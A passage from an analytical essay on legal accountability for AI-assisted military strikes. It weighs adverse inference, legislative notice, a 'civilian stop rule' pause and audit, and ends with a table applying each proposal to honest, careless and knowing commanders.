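The inference is fairer to the accused if the prosecutor proves that she deleted the log herself. The burden of proof then stays with the prosecutor, because the deletion is a fact about her conduct, and the judges can ask whether she had an innocent reason for it. Prosecutors can also charge the deletion as a separate offence under Article 70 of the Statute, which covers the destruction of evidence. That charge doesn't require the court to presume anything about the strike.

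The inference has a better basis against a state. The European Court of Human Rights may expect a government to explain a death when the relevant facts lie largely within the authorities' exclusive knowledge, and may draw conclusions if it does not. The International Court of Justice has been more hesitant. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, about mines that had damaged British warships off Albania, it allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the area. But it drew no conclusion when Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy. A compensation law could set the rule in advance, so that a state that lost the bakery log would have to pay and the commander would keep her presumption of innocence.

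### Telling the legislature

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring a government to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. The notice would confirm that the government had established internally who deployed and commanded the system and had assessed proportionality. It would also state the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. The oversight body would publish a redacted summary.

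Such a rule could cover the decisions behind strikes made with decision-support software, such as adopting a system or lowering its minimum score. It could not cover the individual strikes, because at the pace of the Iran war's first two weeks, legislators would receive about 1,300 notices in 72 hours. If the general had to report lowering the minimum score from 90 to 80, along with the test results, investigators would have a dated statement of what he knew. Leaving out the test report would also be evidence.

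The practical obstacle is secrecy law. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The statutes that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude specific ongoing operations. Legislatures can change this, and American law already requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 48 hours about some lethal operations outside major war zones.

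An armed force might also send empty forms. Malik and colleagues would therefore let the oversight body question the reviewers in closed session, because they think a false story is harder to maintain in person than on paper. They say they know of no direct test of this idea. Legislators may also have little desire to spend time on these sessions.

If a committee stays silent, the general could have a new excuse, that the politicians knew and did not object. That would not change what he knew, but it might make a prosecution less likely. The notice is most useful as a copy outside the armed force's control, though a criminal court would still need permission to see it.

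### Pausing the system after grave harm

In a July 2026 article in *Foreign Policy In Focus*, Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" for the United States. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions. Independent reviewers would examine the data and the approval process, and the Pentagon would publicly explain what the system had done. Hudson modeled the rule on the "error budget" of software companies, which stop releasing new features once a service's failures exceed an agreed limit.

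The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would do less. According to Hudson, it would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that supports or materially influences target development and recommendations to attack, but would not make suspension automatic after a disaster. The ICRC already recommends that armed forces re-test or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality.

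A pause could lead to more deaths if people choose targets less accurately without the software. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output. An enemy might also invent civilian deaths to get a useful system switched off.

Limiting the suspension to comparable missions would address much of this objection. After Minab, the Pentagon could have stopped using Maven for fixed sites with old records until someone had checked recent imagery, while still using it against missile launchers in the open. Requiring credible evidence would prevent a bare accusation from triggering a suspension, although investigators might need days to tell the two apart.

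A rule could also count smaller mistakes. Suppose an air force accepts one wrong target in 100. If that is the true rate and the mistakes are independent, four or more wrong targets in 100 strikes would occur less than 2 per cent of the time. Four mistakes would therefore be a good reason to pause and investigate, even if no single strike had caused grave harm.

The notice of a pause may be more useful to a prosecutor than the audit, because it would help prove when each officer who read it learned of the software's mistakes. The audit would help show what went wrong in the first strike, but witnesses might not speak freely if prosecutors could use everything they said against them. The US Air Force deals with this problem after plane crashes by running a confidential safety inquiry and a separate accident investigation. An AI audit could be split the same way, as long as both teams received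 the original logs.

### Three commanders under each proposal

The table applies each proposal to the bakery strike. The honest commander checked and was still wrong, the careless one never checked, and the knowing one knew about the families. Under present law, the ICC could convict only the knowing commander, and only with enough evidence. The commander who suspected is not in the table. Of these proposals, only recklessness and strict liability would make her guilty of a war crime.

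| Proposal | Gap it addresses | Honest commander | Careless commander | Knowing commander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessness is enough | Legal | No change | Usually no change, since she was unaware of the risk | Easier to convict, because proof of a serious, unjustified risk would do |
| Knowledge test for genocide | Legal | No change | No change | Guilty of genocide only if she also knew of a plan to destroy the group |
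| Strict criminal liability | Both, by removing the mental element | Convicted without fault | Convicted | Convicted without proof of what she knew |
| War torts | Neither | The state pays and she stays free | The state pays, and she may face discipline | The state pays, and a prosecutor still has to prove her guilt |
| Named approver with reasons | Evidence | Easier to clear | The record shows a blank, a false reason or a review she would otherwise have skipped | A false reason may expose her |
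| Adverse inference against the state | Evidence, outside the criminal trial | A missing log costs the state, not her | The same | The same, unless she destroyed the log herself |
| Notice to the legislature | Evidence, mainly about superiors | May show that the general withheld the test report | May show who set her pace of work | Little change |
| Pause and audit | Evidence, mainly for later strikes | An earlier pause might have prevented her mistake | An earlier warning that she read would make her aware of the risk | An earlier warning would make it harder to claim that she trusted the score |
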